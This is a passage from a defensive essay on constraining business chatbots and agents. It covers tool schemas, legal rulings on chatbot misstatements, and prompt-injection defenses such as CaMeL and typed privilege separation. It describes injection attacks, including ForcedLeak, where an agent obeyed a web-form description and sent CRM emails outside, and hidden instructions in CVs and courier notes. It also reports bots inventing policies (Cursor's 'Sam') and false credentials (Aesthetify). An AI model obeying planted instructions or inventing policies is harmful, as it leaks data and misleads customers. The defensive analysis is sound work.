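A schema that only requires the price to be a number would have accepted Tenable's $0, because zero is a valid number. Developers can add a range if the vendor's decoder supports ranges, but the same range applies to everyone, and the right limit for a refund depends on the order. Similarly, checking that an order number has eight digits doesn't show that the order belongs to the customer.

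An application can get around this by writing each conversation a new schema that permits only the customer's two order numbers, much as the old page did when it filled its menu. This costs some money. Vendors charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored (a tenth of the usual price for Claude, according to Shazal and Koen), but the discount applies only up to the first character that differs from an earlier request. Tool definitions come near the start of every request and are normally the same for all customers. If they include one customer's order numbers, the application pays full price at least once per conversation for everything after those numbers.

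Shazal and Koen propose checking identifiers on the server and leaving the schema unchanged. The software records every identifier it has given the model during the session and refuses all others. For example, the model can add a product to the cart only if a search or an earlier order supplied its identifier. An identifier that the model made up, or that somebody planted in a product review, is refused before it reaches the shop's systems.

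### Letting the model only select

The fixed list is the strictest design in the table. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it the *action-selector pattern* in their security paper. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, ordinary code carries them out, and the results don't go back to the model. In their example, a customer service bot can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or for payment details.

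Because the model never receives the results, hidden instructions in a document or database record can't reach it. A customer can still get the model to pick an odd action, but only from a list that the company should already consider safe for that customer. A slightly looser version lets the model fill in blanks in templates, but then someone has to check what it enters.

This pattern resembles older chatbots with fixed lists of intents, except that a language model understands far more ways of phrasing a request. It also has their main weakness, which is that the bot can't fulfil a customer's reasonable request if the developers didn't think of it. Whoever writes the list of actions has to do most of the work. In the file-sorting example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that the pattern loses most of the appeal of using a language model, because the assistant can no longer look inside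 files to decide where they belong.

That seems a reasonable trade-off for a shop's ten most common requests. Somebody had to design the buttons on the old page too, and the company can extend the list when it sees customers asking for things that aren't on it.

### Keeping prices out of the request

The remedy for the early shopping carts was to look up the price on the server, and this works just as well when the request comes from a model.

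OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, which sets out how merchants accept orders through ChatGPT, follows this rule. To start a purchase, ChatGPT sends the merchant's server an item's identifier and a quantity. The request has no price field, so ChatGPT cannot submit a lower price, however persuasive the customer is. The server returns the base amount, any discount, the tax and the total. In one example, the buyer switches from standard to express shipping and the total rises from 430 to 830, but ChatGPT's request contains only the identifier of the express option.

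Quantities are different, because the customer has to choose them. Shops often cap them, for instance at four concert tickets per person, and a cap that worked on a web page may fail with an agent. Suppose the cart holds two tickets and the model sends two calls at once, each adding two more. If the server handles them in parallel, it checks each call against a cart of two tickets, calculates a total of four and accepts both. The cart ends up with six. Shazal and Koen therefore recommend checking what the total would be after each change, and making the changes to a cart one at a time. The server then rejects the second call, because it would raise the total from four to six.

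They apply the same rule to agents that work for the shop's own staff, capping price changes, discounts, restocking and campaign budgets. Anthropic's *Commerce agent*, a developer guide to the same design, adds that the software checks these caps when the model proposes a change and again when the change takes effect, in case the caps have changed in between.

A percentage cap also needs a fixed starting point. If the server allows price cuts of up to 10% and measures each one from the current price, ten full cuts in a row take a $100 item down to about $35. Measuring from the price at the start of the week would block the second cut. But a manager who wants to clear old stock at a third of the price would then have to change the cap first or set the price elsewhere.

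### A pricing system in daily use

*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a state-owned tourism company uses to price group trips across seven scenic areas. These prices are too complicated for a simple lookup because the company has more than 1,000 active pricing policies, with conditions on season, group size, age and type of customer. New policies keep adding conditions that nobody had planned for, and a conventional form would need new fields each time. The orders are irregular too, since 97% of them arrive as screenshots of chat messages.

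The system divides the work between the model and ordinary code:

1. When the company issues a policy, the model turns it into a tree of conditions. Every path through the tree ends in exactly one price and one unit, such as "per person". Code checks the tree, for example for negative prices, contradictory rules and services that aren't in the catalog. Managers can correct it before they publish it.
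2. When an order comes in, the model extracts the dates, the group size, the customer and the services into a form that an employee can edit.
3. Code works out which bundles of services could make up the order, and discards policies that have expired or don't apply to this customer.
4. The model picks a path through a remaining tree and points to the words in the order that support its choice.
5. Code takes the price at the end of the path and calculates the total.

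Employees can change the path, the tree, the bundle or the list of services. In six months the system processed 3,960 orders, and the team that handles them shrank from 15–20 people to three. An order used to take about ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues give the new time as under two minutes in one part of their paper and about three in another.

They also report no fatal pricing errors in the subset of 1,349 orders they measured, which contained 2,598 priced products. A fatal error meant an invalid unit, a total that didn't add up, or a price that appeared in no approved tree. Since code copies the price from the tree and does the arithmetic, only a software bug could produce most such errors. The result is therefore good evidence that the software works as designed, but little evidence of how well the model chooses.

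All 2,598 products had a valid unit, but only 2,214 of them (85.2%) had the right price per unit. The other 384 prices came from approved trees but were wrong for the order. Some depended on proof that the order didn't contain, such as a military ID for a discount. In other cases, the software had misread the screenshot. An employee who notices a wrong price can correct it with one click.

Even the 85.2% figure applies only to the easier orders. Employees had to edit the list of services in 47.9% of the screenshot orders, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to coordinators leaving services out or changing them later. The accuracy test excluded those orders, as well as any where an employee had switched the bundle or the tree, or where the dates or group size didn't match the final records. All the data come from one company. The definition of a fatal error also can't catch mistakes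 the model makes when copying prices from the policy documents into the trees. If it copied 80 as 60 and the manager missed it, every later calculation would be wrong, even though it was consistent and fully documented.

Still, the design turned an open-ended pricing problem into a series of choices that a person can inspect. An employee tracing a wrong total has only a few places to look, whereas the error could come from anywhere if the model wrote the totals itself.

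### The refund tool, rewritten

The refund tool from the first example took an order number, one of four reasons, an amount and a destination. A narrower version could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "request_refund",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "wrong_item", "late", "changed_mind", "other"]
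      },
      "share": { "type": "string", "enum": ["full", "quarter"] },
      "payout": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["original_card", "store_credit"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason", "share", "payout"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

`enum` lists the permitted values, and the last setting forbids extra arguments. The amount and the destination account are no longer arguments. The server accepts only order numbers it has listed in this conversation, calculates the refund, and runs the other checks from the inventory of the old page, including the running total needed for partial refunds.

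The `share` argument still allows partial refunds, which the old page couldn't offer. For the $40 blender, the model can choose a quarter, and code calculates the $10 refund. With two orders, five reasons, two shares and two payout methods, 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 calls can succeed. The old form could submit 16 of them, so R contains 24 reopened actions, which a person can read through in a few minutes. R contained 51,984 actions when the server accepted any amount up to the price.

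Some customers will talk the model into refunding a quarter of their order when they don't deserve it, as Anthropic's employees did to get discounts. The shop can work out the cost beforehand. Its average order is $30, so each refund would be $7.50, and 500 undeserved refunds a year would come to $3,750. If that is too much, the shop can remove the option or require a photograph of the damage. It should only offer shares that it could afford to refund to everyone who asks.

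The customer whose card has expired still can't get the money sent to a new bank account. Adding a free-text destination would solve that, but it would also make the worst action on the original list possible again. A second tool, which takes no arguments and passes the conversation to an employee, also solves the problem, but more slowly.

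## Approved wording and generated promises

A narrow tool schema and a strict server limit what a chatbot can do to an order, but not what it tells the customer. If a sentence on the old refund page gave the wrong deadline, an employee could find it and correct it for everyone. The chatbot writes a new reply each time, and usually nobody at the shop reads it before the customer does.

The rewritten refund tool, for example, would still reject a late return even if the model's reply to the customer had stated that the shop accepts returns for a year. The shop would pay no refund, but the customer might have bought the blender because of that reply.

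### A car for one dollar

The best-known case is also the least serious. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes a bot that Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, built on ChatGPT for the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. A software engineer who was looking at cars got the bot to write a computer program, and his screenshots went viral. Other visitors then tried to make the bot act against the dealer's interests, and one got it to agree to sell a car for $1.

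No sale followed, and Business Insider noted that the agreement was not legally binding. Fullpath shut the bot down on that dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive said that visitors had spent hours on their attempts, many of which had failed, and that ordinary customers ask about brake lights and service appointments.

That is a reasonable defense. The visitor knew the dealer wasn't offering a car for a dollar, and the bot's agreement didn't change a price in any system, whereas the shopkeeper model in Project Vend could change prices. The cases are harder when customers ask an honest question and believe the answer.

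### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused to pay the difference.

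The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

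The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for careless information, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract. Air Canada also tried to rely on its terms and conditions but never submitted them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have helped. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

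An employee may have written the incorrect 90-day rule into a script for Air Canada's chatbot. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless calls the rule a chatbot's fabrication, and the case is often used as an example of AI inventing things. Approved wording can also be wrong, but an airline can find the error by reading the script.

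### A policy that nobody wrote

In the Cursor case, a support bot called "Sam" certainly invented a policy. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, noticed that switching devices logged them out. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that customers who contacted support got an email from Sam saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email presented a limit of one device per subscription as a security feature.

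Some users reported canceling their subscriptions. Cursor cofounder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. He later said that Cursor now labels AI-written support emails. Labeling the emails doesn't make the policies in them more accurate.

This bot drove customers away even though nobody had tried to trick it, and it needed no tools to do so. Cursor apparently had no approved explanation for the logouts because it was still looking for the cause. A scripted system would have had to send a generic reply or pass the question to an employee, which would have been annoying but would not have created a policy.

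### Courts and regulators in 2026

The most detailed ruling on a company's own chatbot came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, on May 12, 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on Aesthetify's website said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. In reply to two further questions, the chatbot gave them two other specialist titles, which don't exist in Germany.

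Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, so its answers did not result from any human decision. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had put the bot into operation and had enough control over it. The court cited how easily the company had fixed the problem after the complaint as evidence of that control.

The judges compared the bot with a contract generator from an earlier case, which assembled documents from text that people had written. They acknowledged that a chatbot might work differently but decided that this didn't change who was responsible. They also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They left open whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provokes with leading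 questions, so the ruling doesn't settle a case like the one-dollar car.

Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the claims. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbot statements as to static web content.

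Other German rulings protect the people a chatbot writes about. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable after the chatbot falsely claimed that an association received government money. The Munich regional court LG München I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had linked two publishers to scams. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the Munich ruling and argued that companies should be responsible for AI agents as they are for human ones.

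Britain's Competition and Markets Authority takes that position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Businesses must answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

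By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable in a December 2025 judgment, summarized in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The general-purpose chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not express the provider's will and that the user could not reasonably rely on it. It also found that the provider had taken reasonable care, partly by displaying clear warnings. Sixth Tone reports that under the ruling users must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm.

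The facts differ, as do Chinese and German law. The provider in Hangzhou could not check answers about every subject. A shop knows its own returns policy and invites customers to ask about it, so its position is much closer to Air Canada's.

### Why the right document is not enough

Many developers try to prevent false statements with retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. They might argue that a model given the correct policy is unlikely to invent one.

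Retrieval surely prevents many mistakes, but it is a soft constraint because the model still writes the answer. Aesthetify claimed that its contractor had trained the bot only on the company's website texts and FAQs. Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not accept this, and the court didn't need to test it, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false statements about the two doctors' qualifications.

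At some point, the website did advertise that other doctors at the practice held specialist titles. The judgment doesn't establish why the bot gave the wrong answer, but the model could have attached a true statement to the wrong people. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes the same weakness in search summaries, where a model can combine fragments from unrelated sources into a false claim.

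A link to the source doesn't solve this either. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct page in the very answer that contradicted it.

To repair the bot, Aesthetify instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist) and added a filter that removed the word from replies. The filter is ordinary code, so it is a hard constraint on the word, but a model can make the same claim in other words. The filter also prevents the bot from using the title for doctors who hold it.

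### Templates and quotations

A company can restore approved wording by having the model choose a reply instead of writing one. The shop might prepare the sentence "We refunded [amount] to your [payout method] on [date]." The model picks the template, and code fills the blanks from the payment record. If the model fills them, it can again announce a refund that never happened. For the same reason, code should allow this template only when the record shows that the refund was paid.

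Someone can read and approve 80 templates in an afternoon, but they must also be translated and kept current. Customers can no longer get a single answer to an unusual question, such as whether a gift bought by someone abroad can go back to a local store. The model can also pick the wrong template. A customer with a faulty blender who receives the approved sentence about unwanted goods may wrongly conclude that the deadline has passed.

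For questions about policy, the model can output only a reference, such as "returns, paragraph 4", and code then copies that paragraph into the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through this design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their package leaflets. They assume strict rules: if a patient taking an antidepressant asks about adding a painkiller, even the advice to ask a doctor could be a problem, because it isn't in the leaflet. The model therefore finds the relevant passages, and the patient sees only those.

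Every word the patient sees then comes from the leaflet. But the model may select too little of the text, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a user could persuade it to leave out a passage on when not to take the drug. The design is also inflexible, since patients have to apply the text to their own situation. The researchers suggest a friendlier version in which the model summarizes the passages without seeing the question, but the model would then again be writing its own statements.

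Quoting the existing page would have served Air Canada's customers well. Its rule against applying after travel was one sentence long, and Moffatt could have understood it without a summary.

### Removing the customer's wording

*Context minimization* means deleting text from the model's input once the system no longer needs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a customer who asks for a quote on a new car and tries to make the model give a large discount. With invented prices, it could work like this:

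1. The model turns the customer's message into a database query, for example for this year's offers on one type of pickup.
2. Code runs the query and gets two offers, at $41,000 and $44,500.
3. Code removes the customer's message from the model's input.
4. The model writes the reply from the two offers.

In step 4, the model can't follow the customer's instructions about the price because it no longer has them. The customer can still influence the query in step 1, so the database should return only offers that any customer may see.

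If the query has a free-text field for notes, it can also carry the customer's wording forward, and an instruction might survive there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this problem with a medical chatbot that summarizes a patient's symptoms, obtains a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and then explains it. Deleting the patient's message leaves the summary, which may contain parts of the message. The designers could delete the summary too, but then the explanation couldn't respond to anything the patient described. Or they could restrict the summary to fixed fields with no open-ended text, so that it can't contain instructions. The car query could likewise have fields only for type, year and budget.

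Whatever doesn't fit in those fields is lost. A customer who also asked whether a wheelchair fits behind the seats gets two prices but no answer to that question. The application can handle a follow-up question about "the cheaper one" only if it has stored the earlier offers.

This design would have helped the Chevrolet dealer, but probably not Cursor or Aesthetify, whose customers asked ordinary questions. The model still writes the reply, so it could give a price of $41,000 as $14,000. To rule that out, code has to insert the price, as in a template.

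### Human agents also misstate policy

People who answer phones get policies wrong too. Moffatt also called Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and a representative quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 for each flight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about applying late. The tribunal also made an error, adding up the two tickets to C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, which reduced Moffatt's damages by C$10.

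A company that replaces a call center with a chatbot should compare the chatbot's error rate with the employees', and the chatbot may do better. That comparison is irrelevant if the chatbot replaces a web page or a script, because the company is then giving up wording it could check in advance.

A company may be able to accept the cost of its chatbot's wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot answers 200,000 policy questions a year and gets one in 500 wrong, or 400 in total. If one in 20 of those wrong answers leads to a $650 claim, the company pays $13,000 a year. A clinic can't reason this way if its patients choose surgeons based on a chatbot's answers.

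The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are scattered. Employees tend to make different mistakes, whereas one model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a common question. If 5,000 customers get that answer, the cost at the same claim rate is $162,500. However, the company can search the chatbot's transcripts for the wrong answer and write to every customer who received it, which is seldom possible after phone calls.

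## Keeping data separate from instructions

The chatbots of Air Canada, Cursor and Aesthetify gave wrong answers to ordinary questions. A natural-language interface is also vulnerable to prompt injection, for example through a courier's note. A form prevents such injection by giving every field a fixed role. The shop stores whatever a customer types under "name" as a name, even if it is a command.

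CERT.at (2025), an Austrian computer emergency team, describes people who typed processing instructions into fields meant for content. Programs, and people who didn't know the language, treated these instructions as literal content, such as text to print on a T-shirt. This is a nuisance for customers who meant the instruction seriously, but it also means that a stranger's text can't make the shop do anything.

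### How databases restored the separation

Web forms lost this property once before, when programs began to pass typed text to databases. Suppose a program looks up a customer's balance by pasting the name from a form into an SQL query:

```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'
```

The programmer wrote everything except `Smith`. If the customer's name is O'Brien, the program sends this instead:

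```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in `O'Brien` ends the name early. The database takes `O` as the name, tries to interpret `Brien'` as part of the command, and reports an error. Someone who enters valid SQL after the apostrophe can use the name field to change the query, for example to get other customers' balances. This is called SQL injection.

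The remedy is a *parameterized query*, which has a placeholder where the name belongs:

```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The developer defines the whole command first, and the program passes the name separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that with this method "the database will always distinguish between code and data". A customer named O'Brien gets the correct account balance. If an attacker enters text meant to change the command, the database treats it as a name and finds no matching customer.

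Placeholders can't stand in for some parts of a query, such as a table name or the direction of a sort. In those cases, OWASP recommends converting the input to a Boolean (true or false) or matching it against a list, and letting the program's code supply the SQL. If a customer chooses "highest first", the program converts that choice to `true` and then turns `true` into `DESC`, so the customer's own words never enter the query.

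Telephone engineers solved a similar problem by separating control signals from voices. The network once carried both on the same line, so a caller could issue a command by whistling the right tone. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a standard adopted in the 1980s moved the control signals to another channel, so whistling no longer worked.

### Why a prompt has no placeholder

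In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argued that a prompt, the text that a model receives as input, has no equivalent of SQL's question-mark placeholder. David C is the centre's technical director for platforms research.

A database handles commands and values differently, so a developer can specify which is which. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text is the shop's instructions or a courier's note. Developers can put markers around the note, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, all of these add a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make. Research from 2026, summarized by Slashdot, is consistent with this view. It found that models infer a text's role more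 from its style and wording than from the tags around it.

David C therefore compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with authority that someone uses to do what they aren't authorized to do themselves. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can remove the risk completely. In one of the essay's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a request for approval in their CV.

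This argument doesn't prove that models will always be easy to fool. Newer models resist injection better, and a model might learn to tell data from instructions very reliably without a separate channel for each. But that would still be a soft constraint, whereas a parameterized query protects the database against every possible name, including ones no tester thought of. No one can currently promise that for a prompt.

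Like NIST and OWASP, David C advises developers to plan for the injections that succeed. In the essay, David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion on X: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a courier's note could then do only what the shop lets couriers do. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

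### Recognizing input before acting on it

Researchers in *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, had already explained such failures in general terms. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* says that programmers should treat the set of valid inputs as a formal language and write a recognizer, which is code that decides whether an input belongs to that language. The program should finish this check before it acts on any of the input.

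LangSec also advises keeping the input language simple, with the slogan "The power that is not there cannot be hijacked." A recognizer for order numbers that requires exactly eight digits can correctly accept or reject every possible string. If the inputs can be programs in a full programming language, no recognizer can always decide which ones are valid.

English grammar does not mark whether a sentence is data or an instruction. "Please leave the replacement with the neighbor" is a request if the customer writes it. In a courier's note, it may report what the customer said at the door, or it may be an attempt to redirect a parcel. How to treat the sentence depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to decide.

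Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, distinguishes parsing flaws from forwarding flaws. A program with a parsing flaw mishandles the input itself, and a simple specification with a complete recognizer prevents that. A program with a forwarding flaw passes the input to another system that treats it as a command, as in SQL injection. Prompt injection is closer to a forwarding flaw, because the courier's note can pass every check on a text field and the model can still treat it as a command.

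A grammar can still help on either side of the model. On the output side, tool calls are a simple formal language, and the refund tool with its 40 possible calls is an extreme case. von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, classify tool use and structured outputs as problems of this kind. On the input side, *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a converter that turns messages from outside agents into a closed vocabulary, with typed or listed values, before the user's assistant receives them. A language model derives the vocabulary from examples of harmless conversations, so a legitimate request that doesn't appear in those examples may not get through.

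### A contact form that reached the sales records

In 2025, the security company Noma found a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The flaw shows how an agent can treat text from a free-text field as instructions rather than data, long after someone has submitted the form.

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of clients and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets customers put a contact form on a website and saves each submission as a *lead*, a record of a possible buyer. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's Description field accepted up to 42,000 characters.

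The form correctly stored the description as data. The separation failed when an employee asked an agent to process the lead, because the agent read the description together with the employee's request and followed instructions in both. The website visitor was not allowed to search the company's sales records, but the agent used the employee's access to carry out the visitor's instructions. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that in Noma's demonstration, the agent collected email addresses and sent them to an outside server.

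A second control, Salesforce's list of trusted web domains, should have stopped the data from leaving, but one of the domains had expired. Anyone could have bought it for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Noma reported the problem on July 28, and Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates the main fix to September 8. Salesforce took back the domain and blocked agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The reports describe what an attacker could have done but mention no actual theft.

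The fix strictly limits where data can go. It doesn't make the Description field hold only data again, so an agent might still follow a visitor's instruction to alter a record. Salesforce reduced that risk separately. Its *Security Advisories* from August 2025 announced that agents would need a person's confirmation before several standard actions, including canceling an order and resetting a password.

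Under the rule in David C's essay, an agent that had read the description would have had only a website visitor's access. It could have summarized that one lead but not searched the others. The rule would also have kept employees from using the agent to compare a new lead with existing customers, which is a sensible thing to ask of it.

### Choosing the actions before reading the text

Several designs try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base theirs on one principle, close to the NCSC's, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The action-selector pattern achieves this by never showing the model the results of its actions. Other patterns let an agent work with documents and differ in how much the documents can influence what it does.

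In *plan-then-execute*, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and software then refuses every call that isn't on the list. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because both were fixed beforehand, just as an SQL command is fixed before the customer's name arrives. However, the text can change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar. Plan-then-execute also doesn't block an instruction in the manager's own request, such as one the manager pasted from a website without noticing.

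The *map-reduce* pattern isolates documents from one another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model without harmful tools reads each file and returns only true or false, depending on whether the file is an invoice. The agent then emails the files marked true. An instruction hidden in one file can't affect the others. At most, it can get its own file marked as an invoice, which an attacker could also do by submitting a fake invoice.

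That guarantee no longer holds if the model that writes and sends the email also reads the selected files after the sorting, because it could follow instructions in their text. The design is safe only if ordinary code attaches the files, or if the model receives only values from them that can't contain an instruction.

### Two models, or a model and a program

The *dual model* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and its answers go into named variables. A *privileged* model can use tools and refer to the variables by name, but it never receives their contents or the untrusted text. Ordinary software inserts the contents when it carries out a tool call.

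For example, the privileged model can have the quarantined model find an email address in a document, and then send a report to the address in the variable. The document's author can't make the privileged model do anything else with its tools, but can control what the variable contains and so may receive the report.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call this kind of attack data injection. The text contains a false fact, rather than instructions, and the agent uses it for a task the user requested. Their system also replaces untrusted data with references and adds checks wherever such data would affect a privileged action.

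*Code-then-execute* extends the dual model with a written program. The best-known version is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
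3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result as a variable.
4. Every value carries a label that records its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

The labels address the weakness of the dual model by recording where each argument came from. A policy can use them to block sending a confidential report to an address that came from the document, while still allowing an address that the user typed.

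An attacker can still influence any value that the policy accepts, as well as which part of the program runs. If the program issues a refund when the courier's note reports damage and otherwise asks for a photograph, the courier decides which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, calls this branch steering and reports that some of the risk remained even with additional defenses. The courier can't cause anything outside the program, so the remedy is to write programs in which every branch is acceptable.

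The labels must also be correct, which is difficult. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) identified gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If the program leaves a variable unchanged because of a secret value, the variable reveals something about the secret, but its label doesn't show this. Garby and colleagues built their own language for agents and used a proof checker to prove that its interpreter tracks labels soundly. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put the checks in the right places.

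### Passing only numbers and listed values

Some tasks are impossible if the privileged model never learns what the text says. A model that fixes software bugs needs to know what the bug report is about, but anyone can write a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans and items from a list that the developer wrote. The vendor's structured-output feature enforces this limit, so free text can't get through. In effect, the quarantined model reads the document and fills in a form about it. OWASP's advice on sort order relies on the same idea.

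Jacob and colleagues tested three agents with and without this restriction. The first two used the model GPT-4o, and the bug fixer used GPT-5.2.

| Task | What the privileged model learns from untrusted text | Tasks completed, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
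| Fixing a bug | Type of bug, file number, line numbers and similar values | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The scheduling result is the most encouraging for a business, since the agent performed as well with the restriction as without it and a meeting request can be reduced to a few time slots. The shopping agent failed at nearly four in five tasks even without the restriction, so its result is weaker evidence of how much the restriction hurts performance. Bug reports often contain explanations that no list of categories can capture, and the agent handling them succeeded about a third less often under the restriction. The bug form, which had about 50 categories, also took considerable testing to design.

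The guarantee covers only instructions, so a dishonest reviewer can still praise a bad product and get it a score of 10. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one false review among twenty changes little, but a seller who buys fifteen will inflate the score. The old web page had the same problem with its star ratings.

Numbers also need limits. A long enough list of whole numbers can spell out a sentence, one number per letter, and a capable model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists. Giving each number a narrow range also helps. A score from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible values, so a person can consider what the agent would do with each.

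For the shop's courier notes, three values might be enough: whether the note reports damage, the day of delivery, and where the courier left the parcel, chosen from a list of five places. An employee would have to handle anything else a courier wrote.

### What the separation costs

Most researchers compare these designs on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024. It gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking) and plants instructions in the data that the agent reads. With a good defense, the agent completes the users' tasks and ignores the planted instructions.

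CaMeL stops the attacks but leaves many tasks undone. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defense, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 30.9% of the tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues let CaMeL retry failed programs fewer times than usual to save money, and they note that the original paper reported a completion rate of about 35%.

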